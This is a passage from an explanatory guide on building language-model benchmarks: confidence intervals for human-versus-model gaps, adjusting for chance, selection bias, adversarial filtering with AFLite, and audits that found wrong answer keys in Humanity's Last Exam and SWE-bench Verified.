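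One reason may be that a PhD covers a much narrower area than a field such as biology or physics. *SciPredict* tried to reduce this problem by matching participants to questions in their own subfields. About 74% of them had doctorates, 18% master's degrees and 8% bachelor's degrees, so even a matched group of experts can vary in training. A team that recruits specialists should record who answered which question and check whether the score rises when it counts only the people working closest to each topic.

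## Deciding which gaps are large enough

Wang and colleagues tested people on only 100 of BoolQ's 3,245 test items, and a different hundred might have given a human score several points higher or lower. Before comparing headroom with a cut-off, a team needs to know how far the measured gap could be from the gap it would find with an unlimited supply of similar items. Few benchmark builders work this out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

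### The margin of error

The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for it that treat a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger pool. If people and the machine answer separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( h(1 − h)/n_h + m(1 − m)/n_m )

where h and m are the two accuracies as fractions, and n_h and n_m are the numbers of items. On BoolQ, people scored 0.89 on 100 items and BERT++ scored 0.79 on 3,245:

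SE = √( 0.89 × 0.11/100 + 0.79 × 0.21/3,245 ) = 0.032

BoolQ's headroom, the gap between the human and BERT++ scores, is 10.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 3.7 to 16.3 points. Uncertainty in the human score accounts for 95% of the squared standard error, so testing BERT++ on more items would barely narrow the interval.

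A team that measures the human baseline on 100 items can't reliably tell a 6-point gap from a 10-point one, and SuperGLUE's cut-off seems to lie in that range. Suppose the cut-off is 8 points. A task with a true gap of 6 points would pass about 27% of the time, and a task with a true gap of 10 would fail just as often. With 400 items, both error rates fall to about 12%. A team also needs roughly 400 items (418 if the human score equals BoolQ's) to estimate the human score to within 3 points. It would need about 640 to have an 80% chance of showing that a true 10-point gap is larger than 6 points.

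The simple formula fails when people get everything right. On COPA, people answered all 100 items correctly, so h(1 − h) is zero and the formula leaves no uncertainty in the human score, even though people could still make mistakes on other items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals from this kind of formula in simulations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the items, also did badly, and Arawjo advises against it for samples under 100.

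Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate and which never shrinks to nothing. It puts the human score on COPA between 96.3 and 100. To get a lower bound on the gap, a team can combine the lower end of the human interval (l) with the upper end of the machine interval (u):

Lower bound = (h − m) − √( (h − l)² + (u − m)² )

For BoolQ this gives 2.2 points instead of 3.7. The upper bound, calculated the same way from the opposite ends, is 15.0.

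Both methods assume that the items are unrelated. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a test of this kind. Similarly, MultiRC's 1,800 proposed answers belong to only 166 questions.

The formulas also leave out the uncertainty that comes from which people were tested. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with five people on 37 reasoning questions and found that the sample of people added about as much uncertainty as the sample of questions. If that were true of BoolQ, the simple interval would widen to about 1 to 19 points. The effect is probably smaller for BoolQ because its human score comes from majority votes.

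### Scoring people and the machine on the same items

If people and the machine find the same items hard, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and the gap changes less. Suppose both answer the same 100 BoolQ items. They are both right on 75 and both wrong on 7, while only people are right on 14 and only BERT++ on 4. The items with the same outcome cancel out, so the gap is 14 − 4 = 10 points. Its standard error also depends on the 18 items where the outcomes differ:

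SE = √( 14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/100 ) / 100 = 0.041

McNemar's test also uses only those 18 items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the standard way to compare two systems on the same items.

The table compares this design with the alternatives, assuming the same overlap between people's mistakes and BERT++'s.

| How the team scores BoolQ | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
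|---|---|---|
| People on 100 items, BERT++ on a different 100 | 5.1 | ±10.1 |
| People and BERT++ on the same 100 items | 4.1 | ±8.1 |
| People on 100 items, BERT++ on all 3,245 | 3.2 | ±6.3 |
| People and BERT++ on the same 400 items | 2.1 | ±4.0 |
| People on 400 items, BERT++ on all 3,245 | 1.7 | ±3.4 |

Shared items give a more precise estimate of the gap than separate samples of the same size, but on BoolQ, running the machine on the whole test set is better still and takes very little compute. Using only the 100 shared items would be more precise if the correlation between people's and BERT++'s results on each item were above 0.63. With these two scores, the correlation can't be higher than 0.68, so BERT++ would have to miss nearly every item that people missed.

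A team can score the machine on the whole test set and then look up its score on the items that people answered. If BERT++ scored 85% on 100 such items and 79% overall, those items were probably easier than average, and the human score is probably a little too high.

With prompted models, a team can also reduce the noise between runs by averaging several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging cuts the standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2 when comparing two models on the same 164 items. The benefit is smaller when comparing a model with people, because averaging the model's answers doesn't reduce the noise in the human answers.

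### Adjusting for chance

Ten points mean more on a task where guessing already gets most of the answers right. To allow for this, a team can divide the gap by the distance between the human baseline and the chance level, c:

Adjusted gap = (h − m) / (h − c)

The result is the share of the distance from chance to the human score that the machine hasn't covered. The next table takes the chance level to be the score from always giving the most common answer. For CommitmentBank, it uses only accuracy.

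| Task | Chance level | BERT++ | People | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 48.4 | 90.4 | 98.9 | 8.5 | 17% |
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 | 37% |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 | 35% |
| RTE | 50.3 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 | 34% |
| COPA | 50.0 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 | 52% |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 | 102% |

BoolQ, WiC and RTE have almost the same adjusted gap, although RTE's raw gap is nearly 50% larger than BoolQ's. CommitmentBank's raw gap is only slightly smaller than BoolQ's, but BERT++ has covered far more of the distance from chance to human performance on CommitmentBank. WSC's adjusted gap is above 100% because BERT++ scored below chance.

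The adjusted gap depends on how chance is defined. With random guessing (50%) as the chance level, it falls from 37% to 26% on BoolQ and from 102% to 71% on WSC. The adjusted gap is also imprecise when people are not far above chance. The human score on BoolQ has a Wilson interval of 81.4 to 93.7, and from this uncertainty alone the adjusted gap could be anywhere from 12% to 47%. The raw gap is therefore the safer basis for a cut-off, with the adjusted gap as a check on tasks that have very different chance levels.

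### Gaps in different metrics

Gaps measured in accuracy, F1 and correlation aren't directly comparable, even after adjusting for chance. On MultiRC, people lead BERT++ by 11.8 points on F1, which scores each proposed answer separately. They lead by 27.8 points on exact match, which gives credit only if every answer to a question is labeled correctly. The task would look moderately hard or very hard depending on which metric the team chose.

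F1 also depends on how common positive answers are. Suppose a system finds 88% of the true continuations in a task like Discovering Ongoing Conversations and wrongly accepts 11% of the other pairs. If half of the pairs are continuations, its F1 is 88. If only a tenth are, its F1 is 61, because most of the pairs it accepts are not continuations. Its accuracy is about 89% in both cases. The change in the share of continuations could therefore explain much of the difference between BERT's scores of 88.4 and 51.9 on the two versions of that task.

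Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a machine that rates every message one point too high still gets a perfect correlation. The same increase in correlation can also represent different amounts of improvement. The share of variation explained is the correlation squared, so it rises by about 4 percentage points when the correlation goes from 0.40 to 0.45, and by about 9 when it goes from 0.90 to 0.95.

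The standard error formula for accuracy doesn't work for F1 or correlation, because neither is an average of item scores. A team could use accuracy to select among tasks with fixed answers, even if the public leaderboard will use F1. The team needs a separate cut-off for tasks where accuracy makes no sense, such as rating empathy.

### Why the selected gaps are too large

Tasks with large measured gaps are more likely than others to have had those gaps inflated by chance. People may have got an easy sample of items, or the machine may have had a bad training run. If a team keeps the tasks with the largest measured gaps, the true gaps on those tasks will on average be smaller than the measured ones.

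Card and colleagues describe the same problem in comparisons between systems. In their example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. With 25 participants, the preference is statistically significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose that system. Every significant result in its favour therefore exaggerates the true preference.

For a benchmark, suppose that the true gaps in a pool of candidate tasks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 8. Each measurement has a standard error of 3.2 points, as on BoolQ. The best estimate of a task's true gap is then

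Estimate = 6 + (measured gap − 6) × 8² / (8² + 3.2²)

The last fraction is 0.86, so a measured gap of 20 points implies a true gap of about 18. If the standard error is 5.1 points, as it is when people and the machine each answer a separate set of 100 items, the estimated true gap drops to 16 points. If the team keeps every task with a measured gap of at least 10 points, it will keep about a third of the pool. Those tasks will have an average measured gap of 15.6 points and an average true gap of 14.3.

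In practice nobody knows the distribution of true gaps, so it's better to measure again than to rely on this correction. After choosing the tasks, the team should test people on fresh items, rerun the machine, and publish those results as the baselines. If the team then drops more tasks because their new gaps are too small, it brings back some of the bias.

Testing many candidate tasks also makes it more likely that one will appear to have a large enough gap by luck. If a team tested 20 tasks whose true gaps were all exactly at its minimum, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one had a 95% interval entirely above that minimum. *evalci* (2026) re-examined a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

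### Label errors and the highest reachable score

If 5% of a task's answer key is wrong, a system that always gives the right answer will score 95%. A team can estimate this limit by having careful readers check a random sample of the key. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking, estimates from 197 checked clips that its key is 97.1% accurate. Its best model scores 86.1%, about 11 points below that limit. The estimate depends on one listener, and three of that listener's judgments were wrong.

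Small checks give only a rough limit. If readers find 10 errors in 200 items, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9%. A team also can't safely assume that its items have the same error rate as the dataset they came from. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated that benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than ImageNet's.

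Flawed items are much more common in some tasks than in others. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found 5 bad items among 200 Winograd schemas, but problems in up to 30% of the items they sampled from reading comprehension benchmarks. They inspected only items that at least one model had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

Ambiguous items also lower the limit, but the amount is harder to measure. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least a third of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of text labelled with emotions, can't be removed. If a system gets 40% of the items wrong, it can improve by at most about 27 points. The estimates depend heavily on the method and on how many people labelled each item.

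More context can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates uncertainty that extra information could remove from uncertainty that is a matter of taste. According to the paper, the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since the models might share weaknesses.

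The human score can fall below this upper limit because people make mistakes of their own. Suppose BoolQ's answer key were 95% accurate and people's errors were unrelated to the key's. People who gave the right answer 93.3% of the time would match the key on 89% of items, the score that SuperGLUE reports. A system that was always right would score 95%, which is 16 points above BERT++, compared with 10 points for people. A system that had also learned the key's mistakes could score even higher.

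Later systems passed the human scores on SuperGLUE. Declerck and colleagues list one that scored 92.4% on BoolQ, against 89.0% for people, and an F1 of 89.6 on MultiRC, against 81.8. The BoolQ lead is small enough to be sampling error, since the human score is based on 100 items, but the MultiRC lead is harder to explain that way. Some of BoolQ's answers are also doubtful. For example, according to the answer key, a football player can be substituted twice, but the passage is about how many substitutes a team may use.

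A system can also beat people by learning annotators' habits, as BERT may have done on QQP. The same may have happened in *HUME* (2025), which compares people with models that represent text as numbers. On one emotion task, people scored 45.8% (interval 32.6 to 59.7), while the best model scored 75.4%. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so the model may have learned quirks of the labelling, according to *HUME*.

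### A decision rule

A team can combine these checks into a rule that it writes down before seeing any scores. The numbers below suit everyday-language tasks scored by accuracy. A specialist benchmark would need a different minimum for the human baseline.

1. Correct or remove items with clear errors, then score people and the machine with the same metric. If the machine is at or below chance, retrain it first.
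2. Drop the task if people score below 80%.
3. Keep the task if the lower end of the gap's 95% interval is at least 5 points.
4. Drop the task if the measured gap itself is below 5 points.
5. Retest all other tasks once, with more items and new participants.

With a standard error of 3.2 points, the team has about a 2.5% chance of keeping a task after the first test if its true gap is only 5 points. If the true gap is 10 points, the team keeps the task after the first test about 34% of the time, retests it 60% of the time and wrongly drops it 6% of the time.

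The last table applies the rule to seven of the tasks Wang and colleagues considered, with lower bounds from Wilson intervals. The bound for Query Well-Formedness includes only the uncertainty in the human score, so the true bound is lower.

| Task | People | Measured gap | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Well-Formedness | 88.4 | 6.1 | 4.0 | Retest |
| CommitmentBank (accuracy) | 98.9 | 8.5 | 3.0 | Retest |
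| BoolQ | 89.0 | 10.0 | 2.2 | Retest |
| WiC | 80.0 | 10.5 | 5.1 | Keep |
| RTE | 93.6 | 14.6 | 11.7 | Keep |
| COPA | 100.0 | 26.2 | 21.0 | Keep |
| WSC | 100.0 | 35.7 | 28.0 | Retrain the machine |

SuperGLUE accepted BoolQ and rejected Query Well-Formedness, yet both fall in the uncertain band. BoolQ's bound is lower because its human score comes from only 100 items, compared with 1,000 for Query Well-Formedness. WiC barely passes both tests, so a few different answers could have changed the decision.

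For BoolQ, 300 more human items would probably be enough to decide. If the scores stayed the same, the lower bound would rise to about 6 points and the task would pass. The team should allow only one retest, since a task that gets enough attempts will pass by luck, and it should drop any task that is still uncertain afterwards.

CommitmentBank has only 250 test items. Even if people answered all of them and the scores didn't change, the lower bound would reach only 4.7 points, because the machine score is also uncertain. Under this rule, the team could keep the task only by adding new items.

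## Applying the filter to single questions

BoolQ passed SuperGLUE's headroom filter, but BERT++ answered 79% of its test questions correctly, so a better system can improve only on the other 21%. Many benchmark builders therefore filter individual questions, keeping those that models get wrong and people get right.

Filtering individual questions quickly makes a benchmark look much harder. It also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly counts as failing it.

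### AFLite step by step

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set out to build a much larger set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun questions behind WNLI and WSC. They applied the human half of the rule first. Crowdworkers wrote about 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of the three chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the pronoun didn't reveal the answer. About 53,000 questions passed.

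The machine half was a new algorithm called AFLite, for lightweight adversarial filtering:

1. Represent the items. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and then discard those questions. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train many weak classifiers. Draw 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the numbers, and let it predict the answers to all the questions outside the draw. Do this 64 times with different draws.
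3. Remove the predictable items. An item's score is the share of its predictions that were right. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, but only if they score at least 0.75.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining items until fewer than 500 reach 0.75, or until fewer than 10,000 items are left.

A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can do little reasoning. If dozens of them predict an answer correctly, RoBERTa's representation must make that answer easy to find. In one deleted question, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A system can choose "balls" by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loves.

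AFLite left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original set. At first, each question received about 50 predictions from the 64 classifiers. Near the end, each classifier trained on most of the remaining questions, so a question received only about 12 predictions and its score was noisier.

People score 94.0% on WinoGrande, and RoBERTa scored at most 79.1%. Some of that 15-point gap comes from the selection, since RoBERTa was the adversary model used to filter the questions.

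### What AFLite did to SNLI

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets, including SNLI, which poses the same kind of problem as the GLUE task MNLI. They tried three adversary models and scored RoBERTa and people on the remaining items.

| Adversary model | RoBERTa | People | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all items) | 92.6 | 88.1 | −4.5 |
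| ESIM with GloVe, an older and weaker system | 78.9 | 82.3 | 3.4 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 80.3 | 8.9 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 77.8 | 15.2 |

Filtering turned a task on which RoBERTa beat people into one with more headroom than RTE had in SuperGLUE. The smaller training set explains little of the change, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. The 8.9 points in the BERT row are a fairer estimate of RoBERTa's headroom than the 15.2 in the last row, because RoBERTa had no part in choosing the items in the BERT row.

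Many of the deleted items did contain shortcuts. When RoBERTa saw only the second sentence of each pair, which shouldn't be enough to answer, it scored 72.0% on the full dataset and 48.5% on the filtered one. Guessing would give about 33%, so some shortcuts survived. Le Bras and colleagues also tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch systems that rely on overlapping words. On one part of HANS, RoBERTa scored 46% after training on 182,000 filtered items, 20% after training on 182,000 items chosen at random, and 28% after training on all 550,000. Training on the filtered set made little difference on several other outside tests.

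But the human score also fell by 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may delete easy items along with those that contain shortcuts. They calculated the human score from the five labels annotators gave each item when SNLI was built. If the score is the share of those labels that match the answer key, the average fell from about 4.4 matching labels per item to 3.9. The remaining items are therefore more disputed, and some may be mislabeled.

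### Changing the adversary model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 adversary models. The datasets were SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered only the evaluation items and used the training items to fit the weak classifiers. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the results over several runs.

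Filtering with stronger adversary models generally lowered the scores of all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

Filtering made the models' rankings unstable. On SNLI and MNLI, filtering with strong adversary models left scores between roughly 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread evenly over 10 points would be only 0.6 points apart, so much of the change in rankings could be noise. On the two commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary model.

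Filtering also put the adversary model at an extra disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on items filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They saw signs of the same disadvantage in ANLI, where people wrote new questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds of questions written against it, while most other models scored at about chance.

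Finally, AFLite kept too many items on which annotators disagreed. SNLI and MNLI include five people's labels for each item, and the answer counted as correct is the one that at least three chose. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever adversary model it used. Among the items it kept, agreement fell as the adversary model got stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, comparisons between models depend on the items with the least certain answers.

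Combining several adversary models could spread the penalty and might steady the rankings, but it wouldn't remove the disputed items, because filtering with each adversary model favoured them. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and having models predict how people's answers divide. Most of the models they tested were related to BERT and had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so these effects could differ in size for today's prompted models.

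### The case against a reference model

*CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests how well systems learn language tasks from 10 to 30 examples. Every task had to show a clear gap between people and machines, but within each task the team sampled items at random rather than using a model to select them.

The team considered using a reference model such as BERT or RoBERTa to choose hard questions. It rejected the idea because it wanted a benchmark that favours no existing type of model, and questions chosen because one model fails them can't be neutral in that way. It also argued that adversarially altered questions are often unnatural or unreadable, which is a good objection to rewriting questions but not to selecting them.

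Results that Phang and colleagues published in the same year support the objection about neutrality, but the objection is hard to apply strictly. The gap for a whole task also depends on which models produced the machine baseline, although using several different models reduces the dependence on any one of them. In addition, one of the six CLUES tasks, ReCoRD, comes from a dataset whose builders had already removed questions that were easy for existing systems, as Mukherjee and colleagues mention. SuperGLUE also includes ReCoRD, so both benchmarks contain some questions filtered in this way.

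### Why wrong answer keys survive

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate items and 5% of them have a wrong answer key. A good model matches the key on 90% of the 950 sound items, so it misses 95. It matches the key on only 5% of the 50 wrong-keyed items, so it misses 47.5 of them on average. If the team keeps only the items the model missed, it has 142.5 items on average, and a third of them have a wrong key.

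Writing e for the share of wrong keys among the candidates, a for the model's accuracy on sound items and b for how often it matches a wrong key,

Share of wrong keys among the misses = e(1 − b) / [e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

A better model increases this share because it removes more of the sound items and hardly any of the wrong-keyed ones. The last two columns of the table add a human check that passes 90% of sound items and 10% of wrong-keyed ones.

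| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items missed | Wrong-keyed items missed | Share of wrong keys | Items left after the human check | Share of wrong keys after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% | 432 | 1% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% | 176 | 3% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% | 90 | 5% |
| 98% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% | 22 | 22% |

The human check removes about 43 of the 47.5 wrong-keyed items whichever model is used. With a 90% model, this brings the error rate back to roughly the 5% the team started with, but with a 98% model, more than a fifth of the final set is still wrong. A second check by new people, with the same pass rates and independent mistakes, would reduce that share to 3%. It would take little work, since only 22 items are left by then.

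Real checks may work less well than this. The sound items that a 98% model misses are probably hard for people too, so reviewers might pass only half of them instead of 90%, and a third of the final set would then have wrong keys after one check. Reviewers who see the official answer before working out their own may also accept a plausible mistake. If they passed half of the wrong-keyed items and 90% of the sound ones, 58% of the final set would have wrong keys.

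Requiring several models to fail raises the share of wrong-keyed items further. If two independent 90% models both had to miss an item, about 9.5 sound items and 45 wrong-keyed ones would survive, so 83% of the surviving items would be wrong-keyed. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so more sound items would survive than this suggests, but each extra model still removes a larger share of the sound items than of the wrong-keyed ones.

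Checking people's answers before running the models doesn't avoid the problem. An item has to pass both tests, so the final set is the same in either order if each test gives the same results. The order mainly affects the cost. For example, WinoGrande paid workers to check tens of thousands of questions that AFLite later set aside.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, included questions only if leading models of the time failed them. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) suggests that this rule caused many of the errors that an audit later found.

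FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, ran that audit on 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later ran their own check and estimated an error rate of about 18%.

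Either figure could arise without unusually careless question writers. Suppose 10% of the submitted questions had a wrong answer key and the models could answer 80% of the sound ones. If reviewers then passed 90% of the remaining sound questions and half of the wrong ones, almost a quarter of the final set would be wrong. Such weak review may be realistic. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

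The rule can also change what people submit. A contributor who keeps rewriting a question until every model fails may stop at a version that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer. The formula leaves this out because it treats the error rate among submissions as fixed.

Zhai and colleagues checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions (27%) as released, corrected 1,143, and couldn't settle the other 689. The share of official answers that were right could be higher than 27%, because they recorded faults in the explanations and notation as well as in the answers, and many of the unsettled questions may be sound.

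Their model scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors mattered. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. If the corrections changed scores only on those items, those items made up 18% to 33% of the exam. That range includes the FutureHouse figure and the organisers' own, although the methods differed and the two smaller audits covered only some subjects.

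Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer. A team could therefore use confidence to decide which items people should check first.

### SWE-bench Verified

Humans checked SWE-bench Verified much more carefully. In each of its 500 items, a model must fix a real problem in Python software, and the fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate items, three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair.

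OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found that 82 of the items (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a capable engineer.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one item, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault with a differently named function would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics function, but its tests check the fixes for three.

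A team that kept only the SWE-bench Verified items that o3 didn't consistently solve would have got these 138, most of which are flawed. OpenAI didn't build the benchmark this way. The 82 flawed items are only 16% of the full benchmark, but they make up most of the 138 because, assuming all the items outside the audit were sound, o3 consistently solved 87% of the sound items.

If no model could solve the 82 flawed items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, which appeared to leave almost no room for improvement. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the software's later release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the description didn't mention it. A model's success therefore doesn't prove that an item is fair, because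 the model may have been trained on the expected answer.

Other flaws make items too easy. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its public items were broken. Leading models passed 80.3% of the public items, so even if they passed every sound item, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. For 9.4% of the items, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little and accept incomplete work. Keeping only the items that models fail would tend to remove these and retain the ones whose tests require too much.

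### Rules that allow some models to succeed

After AFLite, researchers continued to select whole tasks by the gap between people and models. BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, consists of 23 tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection. Earlier language models hadn't beaten the average human rater on any of them. When researchers prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, the best one beat the average rater on 17 of the 23, so most of the gaps had depended on how earlier researchers prompted the models. Newer benchmarks often filter single questions instead, and some include a question even if a few models can answer it.

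*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians. After a contributor entered a question and its answer, five leading models each tried it, with up to three retries if a run crashed or timed out. The contributor could continue only if at most three of the five were right, and then had to write out a full solution, which took the place of a human baseline.

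This rule is much looser than requiring every model to fail. The five models solved between 6 and 44 questions each on the final set, so most sound questions would have passed easily. The rule can also keep questions that some models solved, all of which the stricter rule would discard. When a model's answer matches the answer key, that is useful evidence that the key is right, because contributors had to choose answers that were hard to guess and a model would rarely have matched a wrong one by luck. Ten models, counting the predecessors of the five, solved 59 of the questions between them in single attempts.

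The models' answers also exposed mistakes, and many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their own answers, after reading them. Several contributors found errors while writing out the solution. A later review by language models flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. During further testing, contributors corrected their answers to four more questions, in three cases to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. So at least seven of about 103 questions had serious problems after passing the filter.

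That rate is low for such difficult material. Stump and colleagues cite a similar review that found errors in 42% of 350 problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The 5% in the worked example may therefore be far too low for questions that only a few specialists can check.

*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) also kept questions that some models answered correctly. Its questions ask which photographs, floor plans and other drawings show the same building. A program generated 2,200 candidates with four options each, and four models tried them all. Two researchers then reviewed the 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly. They looked for duplicate images, wrong image types and questions that people couldn't solve, and kept 354.

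| Screening models that were right | Questions reviewed | Questions kept | Share kept | Accuracy of other models on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

Fewer questions survived the review when more models had failed them. We would expect this if flawed questions are more common among the questions models failed, but the researchers also balanced the question types and knew roughly how many models had been right, which may also have affected the result. The last column shows that the same groups of questions were also hard for models other than the four used for screening. But on the questions that all four had missed, the other models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

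Some of the apparent difficulty disappeared when the screening models were tested again. In the screening, the four models gave a total of 565 correct answers to the 354 questions that were later kept. In the final evaluation, three of the four (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large) gave 645. The settings may have changed, but the same pattern would appear if some questions were kept because the models happened to miss them. Chance inflates the measured gaps of selected tasks in the same way. A team can reduce this effect by running each model several times before deciding which questions to keep.

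ARCH-B would fail a headroom filter. People recruited online scored 35.4% and the best model scored 83.9%, so headroom is −48.5 points. Participants earned $2 for ten questions regardless of how well they answered, and many had probably never worked with architectural drawings. Parikh and García del Castillo y López call the result a non-expert baseline and suggest testing architects, which would allow a comparison between experts and non-experts like the one in GPQA. Until then, the evidence that people can answer these questions is the judgment of the two researchers who reviewed them.

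*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the opposite approach, developed for training data. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, dropped any math or science question on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the listed answer was more likely to be wrong. It also had several solvers answer each question independently and accepted the question only if they agreed. It dropped computer terminal tasks that a strong model never solved in a fixed number of attempts, while acknowledging that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible.

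These rules suit training, since a model learns little from questions it never solves. In a benchmark, they would delete the hardest valid questions, which are the ones that could measure future progress. Comparing a strong model with a weak one also catches a wrong answer key only when the key contains a tempting mistake that the weak model makes more often. If the key contains an arbitrary error, both models score zero and the question stays in. A benchmark team could still use these comparisons to choose which questions people should check first, without deleting anything automatically.

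## What a baseline gap does not show about a task

The headroom filter shows only that people can do a task and that a standard system does it clearly worse. A task can pass the filter without measuring the ability it is named for, and the rejected tasks may have covered something the benchmark now lacks.

### Four criteria for a good benchmark

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for benchmarks of language understanding. The table sets each one beside what headroom can reveal about it.

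| Criterion | What it requires | What headroom reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Items cover the full range of language and skills in the task, and no system can score near people without those skills | Very little |
| Reliable labels | The answer key is right, and the benchmark deals sensibly with items on which careful readers disagree | A high human score suggests that most labels are sound |
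| Statistical power | The benchmark is hard or large enough to detect differences that matter | There is room for improvement, but perhaps too few items to measure it |
| No reward for social bias | A biased system doesn't outscore an equally able unbiased one | Nothing |

Headroom can even mislead about bias. Winogender, an extra test in SuperGLUE, uses pairs of items that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Its parity score is the percentage of pairs for which a system gives the same answer both times. BERT++ scored 99.4 and people 99.3, which left no headroom. But BERT++ answered only 51.4% of the items correctly, about what guessing would give, while people answered 99.7% correctly. A system that always gives the same answer gets perfect parity, so Wang and colleagues warn that the parity score means nothing without high accuracy.

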